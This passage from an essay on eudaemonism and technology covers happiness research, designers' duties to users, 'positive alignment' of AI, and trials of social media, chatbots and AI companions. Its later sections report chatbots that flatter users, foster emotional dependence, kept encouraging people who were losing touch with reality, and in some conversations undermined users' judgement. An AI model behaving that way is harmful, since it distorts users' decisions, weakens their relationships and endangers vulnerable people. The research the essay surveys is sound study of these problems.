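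Even this kind of effort needs outside help. Vittersø describes the central idea of eudaimonia as the claim that, "given the right circumstances", people can deliberately develop into beings who act well and feel well. The evidence that circumstances matter is at least as strong as the evidence that people can develop in this way. Giving money to people who need it is one of the best-supported ways to make them happier, and they cannot do this for themselves. Norton would take this as evidence that society has to provide what individuals cannot.

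We cannot tell from these averages what a particular person is able to do. A programme with an average effect of 0.29 may help some people a lot and others not at all. A man who tells his depressed brother that gratitude exercises work is right about the average, but he doesn't know whether they would work for his brother, so he has no grounds for blaming his brother if they don't.

### People who want very much to be happy

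Trying to be happy might also make people less happy. Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011), in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?*, explain how this could happen by comparing happiness with good grades. A student who cares a lot about grades will sometimes be disappointed with them, but the disappointment does not lower the grades. Someone who cares a lot about feeling happy will also sometimes be disappointed, and this does make them less happy. The effect should be strongest when things are going well, because people expect to feel happy at their own birthday party but rarely after a friend's accident.

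The researchers first surveyed 59 women in Denver. They asked the women, for example, whether feeling happy was extremely important to them and whether they thought something might be wrong with them when they were not happy. Among women who had experienced little stress in the previous year and a half, those who valued happiness more were less satisfied with their lives, had worse moods and more symptoms of depression, and scored lower on Ryff's eudaemonic scales. Among women who had experienced a lot of stress, valuing happiness made no clear difference.

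The second study was an experiment with 69 women. Some read an invented newspaper article, which said that people who make themselves feel happier are more likely to be successful, healthy and popular. The others read the same article with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. Each woman then watched either a figure skater winning a gold medal or a film in which a man's wife suddenly dies. Among the women who watched the skater, those who had read about happiness felt less happy than those who had read about accurate judgments, and more disappointed with their own feelings. Their disappointment averaged 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 1.71 for the other group. Among the women who watched the sad film, it made no difference which article they had read.

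The explanation is plausible, but only 35 women watched the skater, and reactions to a two-minute film are weak evidence about anyone's life as a whole. Later studies have had mixed results. According to *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, Mauss, Savino and colleagues (2011) found in *The Pursuit of Happiness Can Be Lonely* that people who value happiness more are lonelier, and that encouraging people to value it makes them report more loneliness. But *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness*, a study of Spanish women, found that valuing happiness was associated with more negative feelings and had no clear link with the other two measures of well-being.

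*Do people who highly value happiness tend to ruminate?* describes research by Brett Ford and colleagues in which valuing happiness went with lower well-being among American students but higher well-being among students in Japan and Taiwan. Ford's explanation is that people in East Asia think of happiness as shared with others. Someone who wants that kind of happiness will spend time with friends or help a neighbour, and is likely to feel better for it.

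### Wanting happiness and worrying about it

Zerwas, Ford and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness*, argue that earlier studies confused two attitudes. People who aspire to happiness regard it as a very important goal, while people who are concerned about it keep judging whether they are happy enough. The original questionnaire combined answers about both attitudes into one score. Zerwas and colleagues separated the two. They also dropped a statement about wanting to be happier, since unhappy people would naturally agree with it, and added two statements about worry and distress.

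The researchers used five samples with 1,815 people in total, and measured well-being in three of the samples. On average, concern about happiness correlated at −0.44 with overall well-being, while aspiring to happiness correlated at only −0.05. The pattern was much the same when they measured well-being again six months later. Most of the links with concern remained after they adjusted for a general tendency to worry, although some of the links between concern and life satisfaction disappeared.

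The researchers also asked 159 women in California to describe the best event of each day for eight days, and how they felt about their reactions to it. Women who were more concerned about happiness were more often disappointed with how they had felt, and those who were more disappointed had lower well-being six months later. This fits the explanation Mauss and colleagues had proposed. But the researchers did not assign the women their attitudes, and someone who is often unhappy has more reason to worry about happiness, so concern may be partly a result of low well-being.

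One of the statements used to measure aspiring to happiness was that things in life are valuable only insofar as they affect one's personal happiness. A eudaemonist would think that anyone who agrees with this is badly wrong about friendship and justice. Surprisingly, people who aspired to happiness reported about the same well-being as everyone else, so if this attitude is a mistake, we can't tell from self-reported well-being.

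How people pursue happiness may matter more than how strongly they want it. *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, a 2021 replication study, reports better results for people who prioritise positivity, meaning they arrange their days around activities they are likely to enjoy. For example, a man who plays football every Thursday because he loves it doesn't need to check during the match whether he is happy.

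### Pressure from other people

Happiness can also feel compulsory because other people seem to expect it. Dejonckheere, Rhee and colleagues (2022), in *Perceiving societal pressure to be happy is linked to poor well-being*, surveyed 7,443 people in 40 countries. They asked how strongly people felt society expected them to be happy, and how strongly it expected them not to feel depressed or anxious. In the average country, people who felt more of either pressure had more negative emotions and more symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress. These links were generally stronger for the pressure not to feel depressed or anxious.

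The results for life satisfaction varied much more between countries. People who felt more pressure to be happy were less satisfied with their lives in 10 countries and more satisfied in 5, and there was no clear relationship in the other 25. By contrast, people who felt more pressure had more symptoms of depression in 32 countries, and there was no country where they had fewer.

Most of these links were stronger in countries with a high average on the World Happiness Index, which uses the same ladder question that put Indonesia 89th. People in happier countries did not report significantly more pressure, so the researchers suggest that the pressure hurts more there because unhappy people compare themselves with contented neighbours. This is a guess, since the survey did not ask about such comparisons. Most participants were psychology students, with an average age of about 22, and all answered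 only once. Depressed people may also notice others' expectations more or feel them more sharply, so the survey cannot show how much of the misery comes from the pressure.

### Whether this counts against eudaemonism

These studies are all about happiness as a feeling, which eudaemonists do not tell people to aim at. Norton treats even the feeling of eudaimonia as a sign rather than the aim. Mauss and colleagues' reasoning about grades should apply to any aim other than a feeling. A violinist who is disappointed with her playing can still play well, and her disappointment may lead her to practise more.

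There is a little evidence that eudaemonic aims are useful. Li, Yang and Kong (2026), in *The Roles of Happiness Motives in Cognitive Reappraisal and Expressive Suppression*, surveyed 287 young adults twice, six months apart. People who sought happiness through eudaemonic aims at the start were more likely later to handle their emotions by rethinking the situation, which psychologists generally consider healthy. Seeking pleasure did not predict this. But the study is small, and rethinking situations doesn't show that someone is living well.

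Norton's advice to find one's daimon by noticing a feeling carries some of the same risk. A student who checks for that feeling in every lecture is watching his own feelings as closely as the people who worry about happiness, and he may spoil a subject that would have suited him. Dewey's method is safer because people try something for a while and think about the experience afterwards.

Calling a good life a duty could add guilt to the frustration of falling short. Someone who believes she is obliged to realise her potential may feel both when she spends a year in a dull job. Self-determination theory suggests that the effect depends largely on her motive. The belief may give her the energy to look for something better if she endorses it, but it is likely to make her miserable if she follows it only to avoid shame.

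None of these studies tested what happens when people believe they have a moral duty to flourish. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning some people to a course that presents self-development as an obligation and others to the same course with self-development presented as good advice, then following both groups for several years. If the first group did worse, most eudaemonists could reply that dwelling on a true belief can be harmful. Norton could not, because his main reason for the duty is that believing in it helps people develop.

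## What designers owe to the people who use their systems

How well people live depends partly on their circumstances, and software companies now design some of those circumstances. The comedian Esther Povitsky says that she buys books and opens them, "And then I black out and I'm on Instagram." She may just lack willpower, but Instagram also profits when she picks up her phone. Aylsworth and Castro's *Is There a Duty to Be a Digital Minimalist?* uses her case to argue that people have a moral duty to be deliberate about their phone use. Their *On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist* argues that other people, including software developers, have related duties towards her.

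### The duty to protect autonomy

Aylsworth and Castro define autonomy as the capacity to set one's own ends and pursue them.

1. People have a duty to protect autonomy, both their own and other people's.
2. Phones and apps that companies build to hold attention can weaken their users' autonomy.
3. So everyone has a duty to use this technology deliberately, in ways that do not conflict with their own ends.
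4. People also have a duty not to undermine others' autonomy through technology, and in some relationships a duty to promote it.

Aylsworth and Castro call someone who fulfils the duty in step 3 a digital minimalist, a term they borrow from the writer Cal Newport. Newport recommends limiting one's time online to a few carefully chosen activities. They ask for less, so a woman who spends an hour every evening on video calls with her sister could be a digital minimalist if that is how she wants to spend the hour.

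Premise 1 comes from Kant's view that everyone's capacity to set ends deserves respect. Developers would owe their duty to Povitsky, so it does not depend on whether she can owe it to herself to protect this capacity, which Marcus Singer would deny.

Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and the best evidence for it is the way some companies design their products. In *Hooked*, a popular design guide, Nir Eyal recommends a cycle of four steps. A notification prompts someone to open an app, and they do something simple, such as checking their feed. They then get a reward that varies, such as thousands of likes on a post one day and very few the next. Finally they invest something, perhaps by posting again, which gives them a reason to come back. Eyal compares the effect of the unpredictable reward to that of a slot machine.

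Aylsworth and Castro also cite research in which notifications made people worse at tasks that required concentration, even when they did not check them. In a 2018 survey, 39 per cent of respondents, and 60 per cent of those aged 18 to 34, said they used their phones more than they wanted to. Other evidence they mention is weaker. For example, heavy phone use is associated with depression and poor sleep, but people who are depressed or sleep badly may use their phones more as a result.

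The evidence therefore supports premise 2 for some apps and some users. This is enough to raise a moral question about designing apps to be compulsive, though most people in the survey did not say they used their phones too much.

### Whether anyone can perfect another person

Kant objects to a duty to perfect others because people must set their own ends. His objection seems to rule out a duty to make Povitsky more autonomous. Aylsworth and Castro offer three replies.

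One reply is that Kant was mistaken. The philosopher Lara Denis points out that people can remove temptations and obstacles from someone's path without choosing that person's ends. Kant worried that we know too little about other people's ends, but this would count equally against his own view that we should promote their happiness. Parents and close friends also often know a good deal about what someone is trying to do.

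Another reply is that Kant overstated his view. Allen Wood reads him as accepting a duty to promote other people's perfection insofar as it is part of their happiness. Korsgaard adds that parents, teachers, friends and politicians can put people in a good position to choose their own ends and choose them well.

The last reply accepts Kant's claim that nobody has to perfect other people, but holds that everyone may still have to avoid undermining their capacities. Kant himself thought it wrong to tempt people into doing things that would later trouble their conscience. This reply is the most useful for software because developers do not know most of their users and cannot tell what each is trying to achieve, but they can know that an app makes it harder for people to stop when they want to.

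### What developers must not do

The duty in step 4 varies with the relationship. Parents and teachers should actively help children become autonomous, which may mean limiting screen time and introducing phones gradually. A stranger in a café should not tell a customer to turn off notifications. Employers do not have to cultivate their employees' autonomy, but they should not undermine it by requiring them to answer messages at all hours.

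Developers have a similar negative duty. Aylsworth and Castro think that a developer who uses the psychology of addiction to keep people in an app treats them as mere means, more like Pavlov's dogs than rational agents. This duty is narrower than a parent's but stricter, because parents can decide how and when to encourage a child's autonomy, whereas nobody may ever treat a person as a mere means.

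Aylsworth and Castro argue that people's enjoyment of an app is not enough to justify its design if the app also makes them less able to pursue their ends. They do not object to every habit-forming technique. Someone who wants to learn German, for example, may welcome a notification about how many days in a row she has practised. Following the philosopher John Christman's account of autonomy, Aylsworth suggests that her desire to check the phone is autonomous if she would endorse how she acquired it.

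This is a better test than checking for particular features, since the same notification can be helpful to one person and manipulative to another. But developers would find it hard to apply to millions of people at once, and a user's answer may change. Aylsworth and Castro describe a danger that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which a simple score gradually replaces the richer values it was supposed to serve. The learner may start out wanting to talk to her German neighbours and end up caring mainly about her score.

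Kant called it the "greatest despotism thinkable" for a state to force its own idea of happiness on its subjects, so he would have opposed restricting apps just to make people happier. But he allowed the state to use coercion to stop one person from interfering with another's freedom. Aylsworth and Castro think this could justify some regulation of addictive apps, especially of how companies market them to children. The argument is plausible for children, who have not yet learned to govern themselves, but less convincing for adults. An app that is hard to put down interferes with an adult's freedom much less clearly than a locked door does.

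### What a eudaemonist would add

Aylsworth and Castro base all this on autonomy, not flourishing, although they mention that an Aristotelian could reach similar conclusions. The difference matters when people are happy with how they use technology. Suppose a retired man plays a puzzle game on his phone for six hours a day. He has thought about it, likes the game, and isn't kept from anything else he wants to do. His phone use is consistent with his ends, so he is a digital minimalist in Aylsworth and Castro's sense.

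A eudaemonist could still think that the player is missing a good deal. He no longer sees his friends, and nothing in the game develops an ability he values. Norton would say that he is neglecting his responsibility to himself, while Den Uyl and Rasmussen would ask whether he has used his practical wisdom. But none of them would want the developer to lock him out after an hour, because he can flourish only if he directs his own life.

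A eudaemonist standard therefore adds more to what designers should aim for than to what they may force on people. The developer could let the man play with an old friend, or make puzzles that teach him something. Either would be good, but it would be too demanding to say that every developer owes this to every user. A company that sells a torch app owes its customers a working torch and no tricks. A company that promises to teach people Spanish owes them more, because they have given it their time and money to develop an ability.

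### Checking a product against basic needs

Designers who want to help people flourish need a way to tell whether they are succeeding. *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* (Peters, Calvo and Ryan, 2018) proposes a model called METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience). Designers use it to consider how a product affects the three needs of self-determination theory (autonomy, competence and relatedness) in six spheres of experience, from the decision to adopt the product to its effects on society.

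The main reason for separating the spheres is that a product can satisfy a need in one and frustrate it in another. For example, a calendar app may be easy to use, but seeing every appointment on one screen may make someone feel less in control of their time. Peters and colleagues think addictive products often follow this pattern, because they are satisfying to use but make the rest of life worse.

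One of their examples is an online Spanish course. Suppose its designers add a daily streak that resets to zero if a learner misses a day. They could use METUX to ask the following questions.

| Sphere | Question for the designers | What the streak might do |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Do people join willingly, and do they expect to manage the course? | It may attract people who want help with keeping a routine. |
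| Interface | Are the controls easy to use, and do learners feel in charge? | Constant warnings about losing the streak may feel like pressure. |
| Task | Do exercises such as translating sentences make learners feel capable? | Learners may choose the easiest exercise just before midnight. |
| Behaviour | Do people feel more willing and able to learn Spanish? | Regular practice may help, or the streak may grow while their Spanish does not. |
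| Life | Do people feel freer, more capable and closer to others overall? | A learner may talk to her Spanish grandmother, or leave dinner to save the streak. |
| Society | How does the course affect everyone, including people who do not use it? | More people may be able to talk across languages. |

Some evidence suggests that streaks could backfire. Peters and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 128 studies in which rewards for taking part in an activity, completing it or doing it well reduced people's interest in the activity for its own sake, while positive feedback increased it. A streak is partly a reward and partly feedback, so we can't tell from these studies which effect it would have. The designers could make streaks less controlling by letting learners choose how many days a week to practise and pause the count when they are ill. They could also tell learners what they have learned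 to say in Spanish, which is more informative than the number of days.

METUX comes with five questionnaires, one for each sphere except society. According to Positive Computing, a website of design tools, they cover the frustration of needs as well as their satisfaction. Villalobos-Zúñiga (2020), in *A review of Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, recommends the model to beginners but wants more help interpreting the scores. She also points out that its examples start from finished products, which limits their use to someone designing a new one. *Wellbeing supportive design* (2021) offers more practical guidance, with 14 rules of thumb based on the same theory and 28 strategies for applying them.

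People can feel more competent than they are. A learner who has kept up her streak for a year may be confident in her Spanish and then struggle to use it in Madrid. Peters and colleagues regard the three needs as safe targets because nobody can feel too autonomous, too competent or too close to other people. To a eudaemonist, though, the ability matters as well as the feeling, so the designers should also test whether the learner can hold a conversation.

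In 2020, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published a broader method, IEEE 7010, as a recommended practice for autonomous and intelligent systems. Developers first work out whom a system will affect, including people who will never use it. They then choose indicators of well-being from areas such as health, work, community, the environment and satisfaction with life, collect data on them, and use the results to improve the system. They repeat the process for as long as the system is in use. For the Spanish course, this might mean finding out what happens to local language teachers. Developers still have to decide how much a teacher's lost income matters compared with a thousand learners' progress.

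### Positive alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with people's intentions and values. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have concentrated on preventing harm. They call this negative alignment, and define positive alignment as the development of AI systems that actively support human and ecological flourishing while remaining safe and cooperative. Such systems should do this in ways that suit the context and respect different values, and users should decide for themselves what flourishing means. The group includes researchers from universities, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity.

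They compare the change to one in psychology, where researchers who had mostly studied mental illness began to study what makes life go well. In their view, preventing harm sets a minimum standard for AI systems but gives them no higher goal. For example, a chatbot may refuse to help anyone build a bomb and still flatter its users or do all their thinking for them.

Common training methods can encourage this. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how companies ask people to compare possible answers and then train a model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This works well for code, which people can check at once, but less well for personal advice. If a woman keeps asking whether someone who seldom replies to her is interested, she may like the answer "They're probably just busy" best each time. Over several weeks, such answers could keep her from facing the truth.

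Laukkonen and colleagues propose changes at every stage of development. Developers would add good examples to the training text, including ethical writing from many cultures, as well as remove bad ones. Later they would train models on long-running conversations, so that a model could learn when to disagree and when to step back. Models would also remember a user's goals and give more weight to long-term projects than to passing impulses.

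To assess the results, researchers would follow users over time and look for changes in their autonomy, skills and resilience. A quicker measure would be whether people feel their three basic needs are better met. Researchers could also measure what Laukkonen and colleagues call scaffolded success, in which a system helps someone finish a task while teaching them to do it alone. A Spanish tutoring system would score well if its pupils needed it less each month, though a company that charges by the month might not want that.

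Supporting well-being overlaps with preventing harm. Laukkonen and colleagues list manipulation among the harms that safety researchers already try to prevent, and flattery or dependence can be harmful too. The difference is clearer when nothing has gone wrong. For example, a Spanish tutoring program that translates every sentence a pupil types does no obvious damage, but the pupil doesn't learn any Spanish.

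*Positive Alignment* is a research agenda, and there is no system yet to show that its proposals work. Some of them also carry risks. A model that stores someone's goals for years will hold a lot of private information, which it could use to sell them things as easily as to help them.

### What AI developers say they aim for

Some companies publish guidelines for how their models should behave, and these address well-being to some extent. In the constitution it issued for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic writes that Claude should consider people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve.

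In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on users' ties to other people to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under that section, the models should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Laukkonen and colleagues report that a December 2025 update also includes directives to "love humanity, be curious, be warm".

Both companies therefore go further than preventing obvious harm, and Laukkonen and colleagues already consider their documents rich in positive alignment. They would like future versions to specify which aspects of well-being a model should support and how it should deal with conflicting ideas of a good life, and they want the public to have more influence. OpenAI has surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed some parts of the Model Spec where respondents disagreed with its policies, but it rejected other proposals as too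 risky. Because OpenAI made the final decisions itself, the people it surveyed had less control over the document than co-authors would have.

The guidelines are also statements of intent. A model may not behave as its developer hopes, and a company that says it doesn't want people to become dependent on its product may still earn more when they do.

### Whether users can be the authors

Laukkonen and colleagues know that a system that promotes flourishing could become paternalistic. Their main safeguard is to let users and communities choose what the system should aim for. Some may want it simply to follow instructions, while others may want help living up to their principles. Parents could buy a set of values for home schooling from an educational charity, and an online community could decide how strict its AI systems should be.

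Anderson and colleagues make a similar but more modest proposal. They want companies to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. In that mode, users could have the system act as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks through problems with them, or a coach that challenges them. The system would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it.

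Letting users set their own limits answers the charge of paternalism in many cases. Suppose a man tells his AI system not to chat with him after ten at night, because he wants to finish a novel and needs to sleep. At half past ten he feels lonely and starts typing. If the system reminds him of the rule, it is doing something he agreed to, and he can cancel the rule if he has changed his mind.

It does not fully answer the charge. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people who have opted in. Someone who has never opened the settings gets the company's idea of a good life. Requiring systems to respect many ideas of the good life is not neutral either. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that some cultures reject values such as individual agency, and that designers cannot avoid taking a position.

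User authorship may also seem to bring back desire theory, since the system would help people get whatever they want, or would want on reflection. Laukkonen and colleagues describe hedonism, desire theory, objective lists and perfectionism without choosing between them, and hope that a good system would balance all four. But the theories sometimes conflict. Suppose a young man, after thinking about it, asks his AI system to praise every poem he writes and never to criticise one. If the system obeys him, he will probably remain a bad poet, but if it criticises his work anyway for the sake of his flourishing, he no longer sets its aims.

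A eudaemonist such as Den Uyl or Rasmussen can let the young man decide without accepting desire theory, because desire theory is about what is good for him, not about who should have the final say. A company that has never met him has further reason to be cautious, since he may write poems only to cheer himself up.

The two views differ on what the system should tell him before it obeys. On a simple desire theory, the system has no reason to question a wish he has thought about. A eudaemonist would want it to act more like an honest friend, who might tell him once that he will not improve without criticism and offer to comment on a single poem. The offer also lets him try something he might not have known he wanted, as a month's training would for Jayamma at the brick kiln. If he still prefers praise, the system can give it where it is true, and need not pretend that a bad poem is good.

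This approach works only if the user can make the decision. Anderson and colleagues describe reports of people who talked to chatbots for days, slept and ate less, and lost touch with reality while the chatbots kept encouraging them. Some had asked the chatbot whether they were still sane. Like the man on Mill's unsafe bridge, they did not see the danger. A system should therefore slow the conversation down and urge the person to talk to someone they trust, even if they once asked it never to disagree.

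## What trials show about technologies meant to improve lives

A company can follow every guideline for supporting well-being and still leave its users no better off, so researchers also need to test technologies on people. It is hard to run a randomised trial by withholding a technology that nearly everyone already uses, so many researchers run deactivation experiments, in which they pay existing users to stop for a few weeks and compare them with users who continue.

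### Giving up Facebook and Instagram

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, run before the 2020 American presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone had agreed to leave for a while. Meta, which owns both platforms, helped run the experiment but could not block the results.

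At the end of the trial, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Those who had left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better than those who had left for one, and the difference for Instagram was 0.041. An effect of 0.060 would move someone from the middle of the group to just above the 52nd percentile, and is about a fifth of the average effect of psychological programmes such as mindfulness courses. The Instagram result may be due to chance, since it did not meet the researchers' significance threshold after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

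The effects on some people may be larger than the averages. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, while no other group of Instagram users clearly changed. Leaving Facebook seemed to help people over 35 more than younger people. But the researchers had not planned these comparisons, and comparing enough groups will usually turn up one that stands out by chance.

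Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes a day on their phones overall. The experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, rather than with time spent with friends.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reports a smaller experiment that Allcott and Gentzkow ran with other colleagues before the 2018 midterm elections. People who left Facebook for four weeks reported well-being about 0.09 standard deviations higher, and said they spent more time with friends and family. They also knew less about the news. An objective-list theorist who counts knowledge as a good would have to weigh this loss against the gain in reported well-being.

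In 2025 Laura Lemahieu and colleagues combined ten trials of giving up social media, with 4,674 participants, and found no significant effect on pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings or life satisfaction. This is consistent with the larger experiment, because researchers need several thousand people in each group to detect an effect of 0.06 reliably. Neither result shows what would happen if everyone left at once, because a student who leaves Instagram by herself may miss invitations her friends still send there.

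### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026) used the same method with 625 ChatGPT users in the United States. They randomly assigned people to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days, and enforced this with a browser extension that blocked 36 web addresses. Most participants had not been using ChatGPT for company. About 84 per cent said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

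Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with giving it up for a day. Participants also met others in person more often, an effect of 0.18, and felt slightly better supported. They spent no less time working. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. People keep in touch partly through small requests like these, so an assistant may reduce contact even among people who never treat it as a friend.

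Neither mood nor scores on a general questionnaire about thriving changed, so researchers who measured only these would have missed the effect. Two weeks after the experiment, the fourteen-day group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. Its members now also felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Competence and autonomy are two of the three needs in self-determination theory, so this is one of the few results in the field directly relevant to eudaemonism.

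This result is tentative. The differences in competence and autonomy did not appear until after the fourteen days, in a survey that only about 440 people answered. People in the fourteen-day group were also more likely to finish the experiment (86 per cent, compared with 74 per cent). They knew they had given up ChatGPT, so they may have felt capable partly because they were proud of managing two weeks without it. All the participants had been willing to stop using it for $40 a week, so people who depend on AI for their work were probably less likely to take part.

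### Advice and treatment

Help from an AI system might be worth having even if people miss out on human contact when they ask for it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute with a representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Most talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A comparison group talked to it about hobbies.

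Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62 per cent said they had. But so did 60 per cent of the people who had talked about hobbies, so the 75 per cent figure overstates the influence of discussing a problem with the model.

The advice did not improve people's well-being. Their well-being dipped just after the conversation, perhaps because they had been thinking about something difficult, and by the later survey it was no different from the hobby group's. People whose chatbot had personal details about them reported higher well-being than those whose chatbot did not. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

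Chatbots built for therapy have done much better with people who are ill. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested one called Therabot on 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half of them used it for four weeks while the others waited. Among those with depression, symptoms fell 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations further in the Therabot group, and the difference remained four weeks after treatment ended. The result probably overstates what Therabot would add to ordinary care, because people on a waiting list get nothing. Staff also watched the conversations for signs of danger, which a company with millions of users might not do.

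In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent problems rather than treat them. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to get access to Flourish, a well-being app with a chatbot, or to go on a waiting list. After six weeks, the students with the app scored slightly higher on resilience and flourishing. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and a third holds shares in it, though colleagues without such ties recruited the students and collected the data. The gains were far smaller than Therabot's, which is not surprising, since most of the students were in better mental health to begin with.

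### Chatbots as company

Some people want a chatbot for conversation rather than for treatment or help with a problem. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised study by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) lists the outcomes the researchers registered in advance: loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as using it compulsively.

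A summary by the MIT Media Lab reports that impersonal conversations with ChatGPT tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users. People who spent longer with the chatbot each day did worse, as did people who thought of it as a friend. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the first five minutes, and lonely people may simply have talked for longer. Because everyone in the study used ChatGPT, the study also cannot show whether using it made people lonelier.

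Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could reduce loneliness as well as a person could. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes their two-week trial with nearly 300 first-year university students. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some talked daily to a chatbot the researchers had designed to be as supportive as possible, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and those who used the chatbot did no better than those who kept a journal.

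Julian De Freitas, one of Cachia's co-authors, reached a more favourable conclusion with other colleagues in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), after measuring how lonely people felt around individual conversations over a week. The two findings are compatible, because a conversation can make someone feel less lonely for a while without giving them more people to spend time with. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its users. The more relationship-seeking versions similarly lifted people's mood briefly but did not improve their longer-term psychological and social health.

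People may also come to prefer confiding in a chatbot. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial in which people said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, both before and after the trial. Daily conversations with ChatGPT changed their answers even when they had not chosen to use it for support.

The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the service more for companionship went on to have lower well-being, which the researchers attribute to less contact with other people. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* reports a similar link in an earlier survey by the same group. Neither study was a randomised trial, and people who already see few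 friends have more reason to seek a companion online.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn asked whether loneliness or turning to AI for companionship comes first. Zhao and colleagues note that this study was also observational.

*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research by Shaphali Gupta and colleagues on Replika, a companion app. They concluded that such companions can improve psychological well-being, which they define to include a sense of purpose, while harming offline relationships. They began with users' public comments, which may not be typical. But if they are right, a eudaemonist will distrust that sense of purpose for much the same reason that Nozick distrusted the experience machine.

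### Flattery

Chatbots often tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted the chatbot more, and were more eager to use it again, than participants who talked to a less flattering one.

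*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of chatbot flattery that randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to four groups. Three groups had twelve conversations about personal decisions over three weeks, with a chatbot that agreed with one group, stayed neutral with another and challenged the third. The fourth group had no conversations. At the end, people in the flattered group rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, an effect of 0.20. The two groups did not differ in mood or in how much time they spent with other people.

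This seems to be because a chatbot that always agrees makes ordinary friends look worse by comparison. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 in the flattered group. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation made participants expect that a friend, partner or relative would need more effort to understand them. They also felt less need to discuss the matter further.

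The effects are small, and the researchers chose topics on which flattery was likely to do harm, such as whether to end a friendship or refuse to help someone. But the loss matters more to a eudaemonist than its size suggests. Friends help people see when they are wrong, and someone who finds this tiresome after three weeks of agreement may stop asking them for advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot and choose one to continue with. About 55 per cent chose the flattering one, usually because it seemed to understand them best or was easy to talk to. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an optional mode for long-term well-being, but this result suggests that many people may not choose it. However, the participants decided after only three exchanges with each chatbot, and nobody had told them what flattery might do to their friendships.

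People may not notice at the time that a technology is harming them. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it was undermining users' judgement about what to believe, value or do. The study found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand. According to The Decoder, the affected users rated these conversations positively at first.

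### Skill and deliberate use

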